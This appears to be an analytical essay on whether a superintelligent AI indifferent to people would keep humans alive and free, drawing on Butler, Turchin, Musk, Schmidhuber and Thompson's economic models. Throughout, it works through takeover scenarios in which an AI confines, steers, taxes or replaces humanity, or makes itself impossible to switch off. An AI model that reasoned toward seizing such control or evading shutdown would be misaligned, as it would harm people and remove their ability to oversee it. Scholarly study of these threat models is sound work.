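# Would a reward-seeking superintelligence have reason to let humans think for themselves?

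## The argument and what it has to show

Much of the writing on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) starts from the idea that an AI could destroy people out of indifference rather than hatred. A machine far more capable than any person would need only a different goal and a use for the matter and energy that people live on. The essay *But why would the AI kill us?* defends a stronger version of this view, that an AI truly indifferent to people would destroy all sentient life that began on Earth.

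A smaller body of argument runs the other way. An AI that cares nothing for people might still leave them alive, and even leave them free, if their independent thinking gave it something it could not make for itself. Written out in full, the argument goes like this:

1. The agent wants something.
2. Human minds supply part of it, or part of the means to it.
3. The agent cannot supply that part as well by itself.
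4. The supply depends on people thinking freely. If the agent confined them or shaped their opinions, it would get less.
5. What the agent gains is worth more than the resources people use up and the risk they pose.
6. So the agent leaves people free.

The argument is attractive because no step appeals to kindness. If it worked, it would protect people even from a machine whose makers had failed to give it any decent values. Step 1 is true of anything worth calling an agent, and step 2 is at least plausible for an AI that starts out in a world full of people. The first problem is at step 3, because the agent could build machines or minds of its own to supply what humans supplied, which might be called replacement. Step 4 is the easiest to skip, because people tend to go straight from "useful" to "free".

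### The terms

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking. *Letter from Utopia*, Fitch's interview with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, starts from a similar definition. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) note in their survey of the field, *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, that most accounts use informal wording like this and never define intelligence exactly. The word "nearly" allows that people might remain better at a few things. A weaker mind can also help a stronger one without being better at anything. For example, a friend with no literary gift may find a typing error that a novelist has read past ten times. The friend can help because the two make independent errors, meaning mistakes that do not tend to occur together, so each can correct the other.

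A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants only as a means to a final goal. A commuter, for example, usually takes the bus only to get to work. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a superintelligence might care only about counting the grains of sand on one Philippine island. If he is right, we can't assume that a sufficiently intelligent machine will value free inquiry for its own sake. The six steps avoid that assumption by giving the agent an instrumental reason to leave people free, whatever its final goal.

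Reward is the number a training process or environment gives an agent to score its behaviour. Developers use it to make high-scoring behaviour more likely, but we can infer little from this about what the finished agent wants. A pupil whose teacher marks every essay may end up caring about writing, about marks, or about getting out of school. A reward-seeking agent is like the pupil who cares about marks, because its final goal is to receive reward. Other agents trained with reward may have different goals. For a reward-seeking agent, step 2 becomes the claim that human minds help it to receive reward, or to receive more of it.

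Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would pursue the same means, such as resources, self-preservation and control. Bostrom's example is the tax return. Hardly anyone wants to file one for its own sake, but people with all sorts of aims do it because trouble with the authorities would interfere with nearly everything else they want. Other researchers have since modeled the thesis formally. The thesis can be used both for and against the argument that a superintelligence would have reason to let humans think for themselves. Bostrom expects agents of many kinds to value information, and people might be a source of it. He also notes that people are physical resources and possible threats, which gives the same agents a reason to take people apart.

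### Six ways to treat people

An AI with power over humanity has more than two options. It could leave people:

- extinct, with nothing kept;
- stored as data, in the form of scans, genomes and libraries;
- simulated, as software minds or whole software histories;
- captive, alive but confined, as in a zoo or a breeding programme;
- alive but steered, living what look like ordinary lives while the agent shapes what they believe and want;
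- free.

Free human thought here means thinking by living people whose beliefs and aims the agent neither dictates nor steers. The argument has to show that the agent has reason to preserve this, and most of the reasons people offer for optimism support only something less. An agent that is curious about human history can store the records. If it wants to know how people react, it can run simulations or keep a few thousand captives. If it wants the products of a working civilisation, a steered one may be enough. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe how an AI with a deep understanding of human psychology could steer people by spreading values that moved power towards itself, whatever the effect on human well-being. They add that a clever enough AI could ruin people through a series of trades while respecting their property rights throughout; people in that position might well believe they were free.

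Being spared, being useful and being free are therefore separate things. An agent might spare people who are useless to it because killing them is not worth the effort, or it might lock people up because they are very useful.

The essay *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* compares humans to bees in a way that makes the difference easy to miss (AGI is artificial general intelligence, an AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks). It argues that a sufficiently thoughtful bee would understand pollination, see that bees give humans a benefit that is hard to replace, and predict that humans would have an incentive to look after bee welfare. An AGI might likewise nurture people for what they provide, or for what they may provide one day. The second reason is option value, the worth of keeping a choice open until more is known. The comparison fairly supports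 steps 2 and 3. But nothing in the bee's situation corresponds to step 4, because beekeepers own the hives and decide where they stand, and pollination does not depend on bees having opinions of their own.

### A test

A little arithmetic helps to keep the steps honest. Let g be the share by which free human thought raises the agent's total expected value. Let c be the share of the agent's resources that free people cost it, and p the added probability that free people make the agent lose everything. Set the agent's prospects without any people at 1. With free people they come to roughly

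(1 + g)(1 − c)(1 − p)

because the agent does a little better with whatever it has, has a little less of it, and runs a slightly higher chance of losing the lot. When all three numbers are small, their products with one another hardly count, and the change is close to g − p − c. Freedom pays only if that sum is positive and also larger than the same sum for every other treatment on the list.

The second condition is harder to meet. Suppose, with invented figures, that free people add 1% to the agent's expected value, use 0.1% of its resources and add a 0.5% chance of total loss. The net gain is 0.4%, so the agent would rather have free people than none. Now suppose that steering people spoils some of their thinking, so that they add only 0.7% and use the same resources, but the risk falls to 0.1%. The net gain is now 0.5%, so the agent steers them. Even if free thought is the most productive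 kind, the agent will prefer steering if it reduces risk by more than it reduces the value of people's thinking.

The formula is an unpublished simplification made for this report. It makes value proportional to resources, which is wrong for an agent that soon has all it can use. It treats any harm people could do to the agent as a total loss. It also assumes that getting rid of people takes no resources and carries no risk. If an attempt to kill everyone might fail, the value of extinction falls below zero. That makes it easier to justify letting people survive in some form, but doesn't in itself justify leaving them free.

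All three quantities cover the agent's whole future, which makes g comparatively small. Suppose free people are helpful for two hundred years and the agent expects to last a billion. If value accrues evenly, those two centuries account for one five-millionth of the total, while a successful revolt in year 150 would make the agent lose nearly all of it. The size of this mismatch depends on the agent's discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much it values the next period relative to this one. The mismatch is greatest for a patient agent, whose discount factor is near 1. A defender of the argument can reply that some help has lasting effects. One early correction to a plan that the agent would otherwise have followed for a billion years could be worth a great deal. But the argument then depends on these rare corrections rather than on people's ordinary usefulness.

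The sum also has to stay positive. Bostrom grants that someone might set things up so that promoting human welfare is an agent's best way to reach its goal, even if that goal is only to calculate more decimals of pi. But the agent would stop behaving well as soon as destroying humanity yielded more decimals. He concludes that relying on instrumental reasons for safety is dangerous, and anyone who accepts the six steps has to accept that the protection they offer could lapse.

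### From Butler to the survey

The idea that machines will need people is much older than the computer. In June 1863 a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by Samuel Butler signed "Cellarius". It argued that people were building their own successors as the dominant creatures on Earth. Butler expected the machines to treat people kindly, as people treat horses and dogs, because they would depend on people to feed them, repair them and above all reproduce them. He wrote that man would probably be better off in "his state of domestication" than in his present wild one.

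Butler's letter strongly supports the second of the six steps but gives no support to the fourth. His machines would die out without human labour, but they need only manual work, and the humans who do it have no more say than domestic animals. The third step holds only for a time. Butler says at one point that the reproduction of machines will always remain in human hands, but a few lines later he says that the dependence will last only until machines develop reproductive organs of their own, and that people have every interest in helping them do so. In modern terms, humans build their own replacement because it is profitable. Being needed did not reassure Butler, who ended by calling, perhaps ironically, for immediate war to the death against every machine.

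In 2012 Kaj Sotala, then at work on the survey, asked readers of LessWrong, an online forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk, to suggest sources for a category he called "They Will Need Us". It covered claims that AI is no great danger because it will always need something that humans have. He had only two sources, one of them Butler, but felt sure he had met the claim more often than that. He wanted arguments that destroying humanity would mean losing something essentially irreplaceable. He already had enough arguments that machines would do better to trade with people than to destroy them, and he did not count those. Later discussions often do not separate the two kinds of argument.

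The replies offered little. Someone who had interviewed the novelist Vernor Vinge passed on two of his ideas. One was that life is full of dependencies that are very hard to remove completely, so a machine might rely on people without noticing. The other was that people are a backup, because if all the machines vanished, humans would by their nature build their way up to superintelligence again.

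A backup would have to consist of living people, because stored data and simulations are useless when no machine is left to read or run them. But those people would not have to be free. *Living with AGI* imagines survivors of roughly this kind, kept as "tightly managed pets or biological insurance". Captives with a good technical education would presumably be enough, since a disaster that destroyed the machines would remove the guards too. Another problem with the backup idea is that the rebuilt superintelligence would have whatever goals its new makers happened to give it, and an agent that wants reward for itself, or more decimals of pi, gains nothing from a successor that wants something else.

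Another participant argued that superintelligences of many kinds would study their own origins for clues to the aliens they might meet, and would preserve humans as objects of study. The argument was meant to apply even to a machine that cared only about gold atoms, though not to every machine that people might build. One objection was that simulations might serve as well as living people. Another was that the motive would not protect the length or quality of anyone's life. A third was that a single generation might yield all the data the machine wanted, to which the proponent answered that the subject could occupy it for billions of years. The best objection, which restates the second condition of the test, was that even if the subject were inexhaustible, studying humans would have to be a better use of the next unit of resources than anything else the machine could think of, including the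 study of other AIs or of creatures made for the purpose.

Someone else pictured humans as slow nodes in a network of cooperating machines, which would look after them under the same rules as every other node. The reply was that this didn't answer Sotala's question of whether machines would need people, because these machines would spare people as a side effect and lose nothing if people died out.

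The first full version of the survey, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published itself, ran to 60 pages and more than 250 references. In the journal version, Sotala and Yampolskiy group the reasons for doing nothing under three headings: that AI is too distant to be worth attention, that it poses little risk, and that it would not matter if machines replaced humanity. "They Will Need Us" is not among them. The closest argument in that discussion comes from the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen, who holds that single minds always lose to the distributed intelligence of many, so superintelligence will come from a "global brain" that includes everyone on Earth. Sotala and Yampolskiy reply that a powerful AI could itself be distributed, because copies of it could form their own society and come to make up most of the global brain.

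They respond similarly to the economists' point about gains from trade. An AI that traded with people might still prefer to eliminate them and replace them with a better trading partner. They illustrate this with the economic historian Gregory Clark's example of British working horses, which numbered 3.25 million in 1901 but fewer than two million by 1924, after the internal combustion engine had taken over much of their work. Every horse could have stayed employed at some wage, but that wage was too low to cover its feed. The same reasoning threatens step 3 with or without trade. The comparison is looser for thinking than for ploughing, though, because an engine can do a horse's job, but it is much less clear that an agent can build a mind whose mistakes are independent of its own.

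## The case for keeping independent minds as a source of information

Butler thought that machines would need people to feed and repair them. Those who now expect a superintelligence to keep humanity around see people as a source of information and rarely mention labour. They argue that people do and think things the agent could not have predicted. Some add that an agent unsure what people are worth should not destroy them yet. Most also point out that people would use a tiny part of the resources a superintelligence could command, so even a small use for them might be enough reason to keep them.

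### What surprise is worth

Every agent acts on a model of the world, and since the model is simpler than the world, it is wrong somewhere. The agent can't find the errors just by consulting the model, so it needs something outside the model to contradict it. In *Why Would a Superintelligence Want to Keep Us Around?*, the blogger damianreloaded101 argued in March 2026 that people could provide such contradictions. Human behaviour is only partly predictable, and when people break a norm or take up a new goal, they expose an assumption the agent had no reason to doubt.

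The blogger has no special authority, and Elon Musk has put a looser version of the idea to a much larger audience. But the post is clearer than the famous versions about why the people would have to be independent. An agent can generate any amount of data from its own model, but those data will contain the model's mistakes. If the agent also shaped what people believed, their behaviour would reflect the same mistakes, and by watching them it would mostly see its own ideas repeated. The argument from surprise therefore gives some support to step 4, the claim that the supply of information depends on people thinking freely.

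An agent could learn less this way than the amount of surprise suggests. Information theory measures surprise in bits. An event to which the agent gave probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, so each toss of a fair coin carries one. Suppose an agent expects 90% of people to accept an offer, but only 60% do. Its average surprise is about 1.42 bits per person. An agent that knew the true rate would still average 0.97 bits, because the rate doesn't tell it who will refuse. The remaining 0.45 bits come from the mistaken estimate, and the agent can learn only from that part. Once it has corrected its estimate to 60%, people's choices still surprise it by 0.97 bits on average, but it learns nothing more about the rate.

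Unpredictability alone has little value, since a coin toss is unpredictable too. People remain a source of information only if they keep changing in ways that make the superintelligence's model of them out of date. A defender can fairly say that free people do this by developing new sciences, religions and slang, and that steered people would probably do it less.

damianreloaded101 also appeals to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops tracking what it was meant to track once someone pushes hard on it. A school that cares only about exam results may end up teaching the exam. A superintelligence that optimised some internal score might drift away from reality in the same way, and people with objectives of their own could pull it back. This works for an agent that uses the score as a guide to something else. A reward-seeking agent wants the number itself, so it may not regard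 the drift as a mistake.

The blogger acknowledges that the argument holds only while the agent cannot simulate people perfectly using negligible resources. A shortage of computing power could prevent such simulation, as could the tendency of small errors to grow into large ones. Without obstacles like these, the agent would no longer need real people, so the blogger concludes that their value may be temporary.

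Most of what the agent would learn from watching people is useful only because it has kept them. It needs an accurate model of people if it has to predict them, and it wouldn't have to if there were none. The case for keeping people as a source of information therefore depends on their teaching the agent about something other than themselves. In an open letter asking future AIs to spare humanity, Chakrabarti (2025) suggests that data on humans, as an actual case of an advanced species that evolved, might help an AI that later met another one. Chakrabarti also suggests that humans may handle information differently from the AI, in a way that complements it. These are better answers, but the first depends on a meeting that may never happen, and the second is a guess about minds that nobody has built yet.

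### Curious machines

Another version of the argument supposes that a superintelligence would be curious. It might then keep people because they are interesting, whether or not they improved its predictions about anything else. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who works on artificial curiosity, gave this view in The Hindu's *AIs won’t really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017). He expected AIs to be extremely interested in people and in their own origins as long as they did not understand life and civilisation. But in the long run, he said, they would find other AIs much more interesting and would emigrate into space, where there is a billion times more sunlight.

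Schmidhuber is an optimist on this question, but his curiosity argument holds only until the AIs understand us. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Juergen Schmidhuber* episode, he compares the AIs to anyone who loses interest in a thing after understanding it. The arithmetic above shows why this is natural, since an agent that enjoys learning gets nothing from surprises it can't learn from or from people it already understands.

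He is optimistic about what happens afterwards because he expects AI to be mostly indifferent to humans. He told The Hindu that people are much smarter than frogs, yet there are still lots of frogs. He thinks that agents fight when they share goals and compete for them, so an AI would mostly concern itself with other AIs. He also granted that humans have wiped out many species by accident, including some we never knew about. Most of us have no use for the frogs that remain, and we have spared them because we had no strong reason to do anything else with their ponds. His argument may be a good reason to expect humans to survive, but it doesn't show that their minds would be useful to an AI.

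In Elon Musk's version of the argument, humans are useful to an AI as a source of information. His company xAI, which makes the Grok models, says its mission is to understand the universe. Musk told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in 2026 that an AI with this aim would want to see where humanity goes, and that Mars is boring compared with Earth because it is a bunch of rocks. He argued that eliminating humanity would gain the AI very few extra robots or solar cells, each much like the ones it already had. The AI would lose the information associated with humanity and would never find out how people might have developed.

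Patel replied that it isn't enough for people to be more interesting than rocks. The AI could turn people into something else, and people would have to be more interesting than that. Musk answered that many copies of the same robot add little, but Patel pointed out that an AI could build a million varieties of robot. Patel's objection is weaker than it looks, because the AI doesn't have to choose the single most interesting thing in the galaxy. If keeping people takes few resources, it can have both the million varieties and the people. Patel largely conceded this. Musk's case then depends at least as much on people needing few resources as on how interesting they are.

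Musk's argument also depends on the AI having a particular final goal. The six steps were meant to work for any goal, but his argument requires the AI's makers to succeed in making it care about understanding everything, including people. Patel also pressed him on this, noting that Soviet and Nazi scientists did good physics, so a mind can be rigorous about nature without being good to people. Musk said he was offering probabilities, not certainties.

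Even a curious agent might not leave people free. Patel observed that humans try to understand the universe without doing anything to expand the range of chimpanzees, and Musk answered that we have made protected zones for them. But the stronger species sets the boundaries of a protected zone. Musk did not claim otherwise, since he thinks it foolish to suppose that humans could control something vastly more intelligent. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, concluded that Musk does not seem so concerned about whether humans survive, provided the AIs are conscious and intelligent. This is harsher than the transcript, in which Musk calls himself very pro-human and wants people "along for the ride", but people could be brought along and still have no say in where they are taken.

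Curiosity can also be a reason to interfere. Scientists learn more from an experiment than from waiting for the right conditions to occur by chance, and an agent that wanted to know how humans respond to famine, war or a new religion could arrange one.

The futurist John Smart's transcension hypothesis includes an argument against interfering with other civilisations. Smart suggests that mature intelligences end up in environments like black holes and then go through some form of merger and selection. Before then, distance makes conversation between them almost impossible, so a civilisation can only send one-way messages or probes. Smart argues that these would make the civilisations that received them more alike, leaving less diversity at the merger. A researcher might similarly keep two laboratories from comparing notes so that their results stay independent.

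If an AI saw humanity this way, it would have a strong reason to avoid steering people. But it would have to expect to benefit from a merger with humanity, and to believe that humans were still separate enough to be worth protecting from its influence. The second condition may not hold, because an AI that learned from human writing and developed among people has already been in contact with them for a long time.

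### Keeping the choice open

An agent that knows of no use for people might still have a reason to preserve them, in case it finds one later. *Message to Any Future AI* (Turchin, 2021) offers around 40 reasons for an AI to preserve humanity. It is written for a future AI to read early in its development, and it aims to persuade even a paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical machine that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. Many of the reasons concern the chance that the AI is inside a test simulation, or that aliens or other distant minds will judge it by how it treats people. Those reasons would apply equally if human thought had no value. The reasons that do concern human minds depend mostly on the option value of keeping people.

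Turchin argues that the small chance that people will prove useful to an AI isn't cancelled out by the small chance that they will rebel, because extermination is irreversible. An AI that spares people can still kill them later if it finds a reason, but killing them removes every option that involved them. He adds that a mature AI might find uses for people that a young one couldn't think of.

An agent can do better by waiting to learn how valuable people are before deciding whether to destroy them. Suppose, with invented figures, that it would gain 5 units of value by destroying people and taking the resources they use. It thinks there is a 2% chance that people will turn out to be worth 100 units to it and a 98% chance that they will be worth nothing. If it had to make a final decision now, it would destroy them, because sparing them would be worth only 2 units on average. If it can wait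 until it knows, it keeps people 2% of the time and gains 100 units, and destroys them 98% of the time and gains 5, for an average of 6.9. That is 1.9 more than it would gain by destroying them now, so it will wait if keeping people in the meantime loses it less than 1.9 units.

This reasoning is sound, and it protects people even when the agent thinks they are probably worthless, but the agent still eventually destroys them in 98 out of 100 cases.

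James D. Miller, Olle Häggström, Roman Yampolskiy and Alexander F. Miller used the same reasoning in a 2023 letter to a future superintelligence, and Chakrabarti later revised the letter. They tell the AI that if it plans to turn planets into computers, it should expect to learn far more than it knows now, so keeping its options open should be very valuable. They add that, in the meantime, most people would happily keep producing training data for it in return for conditions at least as good as today's.

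One reader replied in the character of an AI that wants only to make squiggles. This AI said it would probably keep humans in some form for now, because doing so takes few resources, but that its top priority is working out the best strategy and it will eventually finish. After that, people survive only if keeping them is the best way to get squiggles, and someone would have to explain why it is. I can't see how to rebut this, though a delay could still be valuable to the people who lived through it. Chakrabarti asks only for a delay, perhaps of hundreds of years.

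The AI could also keep the option using fewer resources. In the example, suppose that keeping people alive uses 1 unit, so that waiting is worth 5.9. An agent that scanned everyone, took the 5 units at once and used 10 units to rebuild people if they proved valuable would expect 6.8. Keeping people alive would be better only if rebuilding them took more than 55 units. The 2023 letter questions whether the AI can be sure that resurrection would take fewer resources, and adds that resurrected humans would trust it less. Turchin recommends that an AI that has to kill humanity do so reversibly, by freezing or scanning brains. He is trying to salvage something from a very bad outcome, but an AI that took this advice would keep most of the option value with nobody left alive.

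A counter-letter, which takes the machine's side, makes a similar objection about numbers. It argues that a few thousand humans would be enough to preserve the species for any future use, just as conserving the three-toed sloth doesn't require a billion sloths. It proposes housing them in a space habitat where the AI could shut off life support if they caused trouble. The argument about numbers seems right for option value. If the agent later wanted billions of people, a population of 10,000 growing at 2% a year would reach eight billion in about 700 years, and a patient agent could easily wait that long.

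The possibility of keeping only a small human colony is a weaker objection to the argument from information. Chakrabarti thinks that a few people among many billions produce insights far beyond anything that came before, and that the rest sustain the civilisation that makes this possible. Suppose one person in 100 million is like that. A population of eight billion would include 80 of them, while a colony of 10,000 would produce one about every 10,000 generations. Anyone who wants these exceptional minds, and can't identify or build them in advance, has some reason to keep a large population.

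Another reader worried that such letters might replace the danger of extinction with a danger of enormous suffering, because nothing in them encourages an AI to maintain lives worth living. The worry is fair. An AI that keeps people in storage in case it needs them later would still have that option if they were miserable, so the option gives it no reason to treat them kindly.

One of Turchin's arguments does apply to free thought. He tells the AI that its goal may be wrong, that its creators know the correct version, and that trying to change their minds may damage their understanding of that version. An AI that accepted this would have to keep its creators alive and avoid persuading them of anything important about its goal. But the argument only works if the AI wants the goal its creators meant to give it. An AI that knows they intended a different goal, but still wants to make paperclips,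 can accept the whole argument and keep making them.

### The price of a habitat

The arguments so far give people a small or uncertain value, so a good deal depends on how little they cost. Turchin allows at least 10 tons of material for each person in space. He gives the International Space Station as 300 tons for six people, which is 50 tons each, and assumes that an AI could do better. Everyone alive would then need about 100 billion tons. The Earth has a mass of 6 × 10²¹ tons, so the share is

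10¹¹ ÷ (6 × 10²¹) ≈ 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹

or roughly 2 parts in 100 billion. Even at the space station's 50 tons each, eight billion people would need only about 7 parts in 100 billion. It is hard to imagine an agent so pressed for matter that this would decide anything.

However, the estimate is for people who have left Earth. Turchin estimates that the Earth makes up about half of the easily available solid matter in the inner Solar System, and says that leaving it whole would take more resources than any other option for an AI in its early stages. An AI in a hurry to build a Dyson sphere, a vast array of collectors around the Sun, would want that material. He replies that the Earth's gravity makes it harder to mine than the asteroids, and that the planet may hold valuable information. He may be right, but the space station would take about 60 billion times fewer resources than the Earth, and people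 who live in a container that the agent built and runs aren't obviously free.

The estimate also assumes a constant population. If the population grew by 1% a year, its habitat would outweigh the Earth after about 2,500 years. Human populations may well stop growing on their own, as birth rates in many countries suggest. If they didn't, the agent would have to use more resources to support them or control births.

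The largest omission is risk. In the test's terms, Turchin has shown that c, the share of resources that people use, can be very small, but he hasn't shown the same for p, the added chance that they make the agent lose everything. He knows that p is larger than c early on, and says that being switched off would be a billion times worse for a young AI than going without human atoms. He advises removing the danger without killing anyone, because an attempt at mass killing would provoke resistance, whereas an AI with its own infrastructure could become indestructible and then have nothing to fear. This is a decent argument against killing people while they can still fight back, but it doesn't count against confining or steering them, which would also reduce the danger.

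Turchin weighs the uses of humans against the risks and resources involved in keeping them, and says that the total must stay above zero at every moment of the AI's existence. He thinks it safe to put the usefulness of humans at 1% of the value of everything the AI has, but he doesn't derive this figure, and the total depends on it. Beyond survival, his minimum standard for benevolence includes letting people do what they want, within limits, and not rewriting their minds against their will. He suggests that an AI spend a millionth of its resources on benevolence, but the small amount doesn't in itself give the AI a reason to spend it.

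He puts the chance that the message, or a more sophisticated one, would make an unsafe AI safer at around 1%. He treats it as a last line of defence for when better ones have failed.

### Which steps the arguments support

All of these arguments except the one from cost support some form of step 2, that the agent has, or may have, something to gain from people. They differ more on whether the agent could get it elsewhere (step 3), whether people must be free in order to supply it (step 4) and whether it is worth what the agent would give up for it (step 5). They also differ on the minimum that would satisfy the agent, which often falls well short of leaving people free.

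| Argument | Steps supported beyond step 2 | The least that would satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise exposes errors in the model | 4, and 3 until simulation is good enough | Free people, perhaps not many |
| Curiosity about people | 3, until the agent understands them | A reserve, or a series of experiments |
| Diversity before a merger | 3 and 4, if the agent expects to merge | A humanity that the agent never influences |
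| Option value | 5, until the agent knows its best strategy | Frozen brains, scans or a small captive colony |
| The makers know the right goal | 3 and 4, if the agent wants that goal | The makers, with their minds unaltered |
| Low cost of a habitat | The resource half of 5 | Nothing, since it gives no reason to keep anyone |

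## The case for taxing humans rather than destroying them

People supply goods as well as information, and an agent that kills them gets the goods they have stored but nothing they would have made later. The economist Henry Thompson (2026) argues in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* that losing this future output might be enough to stop a superintelligence from destroying humanity. He assumes an AI that wants resources and cares nothing for people, and for most of the paper he assumes that no human government can restrain it. He expects such an AI to tax people rather than take everything they have.

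In November 2025, the economics blog Marginal Revolution shared an early version of the paper in a post titled *Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence* (2025). The post welcomed the paper as a serious model of AI doom but added that the point was to build up a literature, not to treat any one paper as the final word. That seems the right way to read it. The model consists of a few inequalities, so readers can easily see which assumptions protect people and what happens without them.

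### Buying zinc or stealing it

Thompson gives the example of an AI that makes paperclips and needs zinc, which people own. It could buy the zinc, but it would rather steal it because stealing is free.

While people are still strong enough to punish the AI, they can fine it, cut its electricity and computing power, or take away its internet access. If the AI believes they would, it buys its zinc instead of stealing it. It will believe the threat only if punishing a theft would harm people less than tolerating it. If a theft does people 5 units of harm, they will punish it when doing so harms them by 3 units, but not when it harms them by 8. So even a fairly weak AI can commit small thefts without being punished, much as societies tolerate some crime because stopping all of it would cost too much.

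Thompson then supposes that the AI is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals nearby. People can move part of their production to a rival that takes less. If they threaten to leave for good after being robbed, a patient AI will take little enough that they stay. Thompson calls this a "market for theft". The AI's restraint depends on the rivals continuing to compete. If the AIs agreed not to accept one another's refugees, people would have no rival to move to.

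The case Thompson considers bleakest is an AI that meets people only once and has no stake in their future. If people have produced a surplus, the AI will take all of it. But if they produce only what they need to live on, there is hardly anything to steal, and the AI does better to ignore them. It might do better still by paying in advance for zinc that hasn't been produced yet. If the zinc is worth 5 to the AI on delivery and ignoring people is worth 4, it will pay in advance as long as its discount factor is at least 4/5. Thompson adapts this argument from Peter Leeson's work on bandits in west central Africa shortly before colonial rule, where trading on credit let people do business with those who could have robbed them.

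Thompson says that people are worse off under a passing AI than under a dominant AI that stays forever, which seems inconsistent with his own ranking of the outcomes. In that ranking, a patient AI that meets people once pays them for their zinc, the best result they can get, while a patient AI that stays taxes them in every period. The two games may not measure outcomes on the same scale. A simpler explanation is that Thompson lets the passing AI trade with people, steal from them or ignore them, but leaves out forcing them to work. Bandits in a hurry might have had trouble forcing a village to work until the harvest, but a superintelligence presumably wouldn't. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* observes more generally that an AI needn't pay people if it can force them to produce what it wants.

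### The bandit who stays

The dominant AI is the important case because it comes closest to what people usually fear from a superintelligence. Nobody can punish it or escape it. Thompson draws on the economist Mancur Olson to argue that it would still hold back.

*Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (Olson, 1993) describes Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s. Feng taxed his subjects heavily but also suppressed roving bandits, and most of his subjects apparently preferred him to the bandits. Olson thought this preference made sense, because a roving bandit takes everything, since whatever he leaves will go to the next bandit. A stationary bandit, who settles down and keeps other thieves out, can collect from the same people year after year. He gets more in total if he leaves them enough to make work worthwhile. He also gains by keeping order and paying for other things that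 raise production, because he takes a share of the increase. Olson calls this stake in the whole society an "encompassing interest".

Thompson's version needs only four quantities. Let S be what the agent gets now by taking everything, and s what it gets in each later period from the ruined population. Let T be what it gets in every period by taxing people, and δ its discount factor. Taxing for ever is worth

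T ÷ (1 − δ)

while taking everything is worth

S + δs ÷ (1 − δ).

Multiplying both by 1 − δ and rearranging, taxing is at least as good when

δ ≥ (S − T) ÷ (S − s).

The numerator of the fraction is what the agent gives up today by restraining itself, and the denominator is how much its income falls if it doesn't.

Suppose S is 10, T is 4 and s is 1. The threshold is then 6/9, or 2/3. An agent with a discount factor of 0.5 values taxing at 8 and taking everything at 11, so it takes everything. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 values taxing at 40 and taking everything at only 19, so it taxes.

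Two thirds is a low threshold. If a period is a year, an agent at the threshold cares about something three years away only about 30% as much as the same thing today. Thompson expects a superintelligence to exceed it easily, since it has no natural lifespan and can keep backups of itself.

But an agent can care about the distant future and still expect to lose control of its subjects. Olson notes that a ruler who expects to be gone next year will seize any property worth more than a year's tax on it, so subjects had good reason to mean it when they said "long live the king". An AI might expect a rival to take its territory, or its developer to replace it with a newer AI. Suppose its discount factor is 0.99, but it thinks there is a 40% chance in each period of losing control of people for good. Its effective discount factor is then 0.99 × 0.6, or about 0.59, which is low enough that it takes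 everything now. In this model, people are therefore safest with an AI that they have no hope of removing.

Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) objects that Olson treats the ruler as something like a profit-maximiser, and offers Stalin and Mao as stationary bandits who don't fit. The objection matters less here, because an AI that wants only paperclips fits that description much better than they do. It has no ideology to impose and no grudges to settle, and if people's labour is the best way to get paperclips, it will look after that labour.

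### Rules the agent makes for itself

Thompson also suggests that such an AI might limit its own power to take what humans produce. People who expect to lose whatever they build won't build much, so they might produce more if the AI committed itself to a fixed tax schedule, a cap on its share or due process before it took anything. If the cap raised its income from 4 to 5, the AI would gain by giving up the power to take more, and the threshold for taxing would fall from 2/3 to 5/9.

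The difficulty is getting people to believe it. Olson, whose ideas Thompson uses here, thought an autocrat's promises are never completely credible, because an autocrat by definition can overrule any judge. He could find no long, unbroken line of absolute rulers who had respected their subjects' property and contracts. An AI might do better than a dynasty, since it needn't die and leave power to a reckless heir. After two centuries of steady taxes, people might well start making long-term investments, such as planting orchards. But if they wanted more assurance than a good record, the AI would have to give them some power to enforce the rules against it, such as control over its electricity. That would increase p, the chance that free people make it lose everything.

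These rules are the closest Thompson comes to an argument for freedom. Someone who keeps a known share of what they make, and can't lose more without a hearing, is freer than someone who lives at an AI's whim. But the rules limit only what the agent takes, so it could follow its tax schedule exactly and still control what people are taught by writing every schoolbook.

The model also gives a superintelligence no reason to prefer taxpayers to slaves. Thompson accepts that the same incentives could produce a "rational slave-owner" that gave people food, healthcare and education when these raised output. He takes some comfort from this because self-interest would protect people from gratuitous cruelty, but it wouldn't protect them from cruelty that raised output. Olson compares the stationary bandit to a rancher who makes sure his cattle have protection and water, but ranchers also fence their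 cattle in and sell them for slaughter.

An AI might gain more from taxing humans than from holding them captive if guarding them took many resources or if captives worked badly. Olson argues that hunter-gatherers had little reason to keep slaves, since captives couldn't produce enough beyond their own needs to support the guards. However, a superintelligence could probably make surveillance systems and robot guards with relatively few resources.

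### When the agent can build substitutes

Everything so far assumes that if people stop producing zinc, the agent has to go without. But it could build machines to produce the zinc instead. Thompson doesn't model this, so the following extension is original to this report and its figures are invented.

Let the agent take everything now, for 10. It pays 20 once to build substitutes, and they bring in 6 in every later period. Replacement is then worth

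10 − 20 + 6δ ÷ (1 − δ)

and it beats taxing when this is more than 4 ÷ (1 − δ). Multiplying through by 1 − δ gives 16δ > 14, so the agent replaces people once its discount factor is above 0.875.

| Discount factor | Tax people | Take everything | Replace people | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 11 | −4 | Takes everything |
| 0.75 | 16 | 13 | 8 | Taxes people |
| 0.9 | 40 | 19 | 44 | Replaces people |
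| 0.99 | 400 | 109 | 584 | Replaces people |

Patience protects people in Thompson's model, but here too much of it endangers them. People are safe only if the agent's discount factor is from 2/3 to 0.875. A less patient agent robs them, and a more patient one makes the investment needed to do without them. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be very patient, which puts it above that range.

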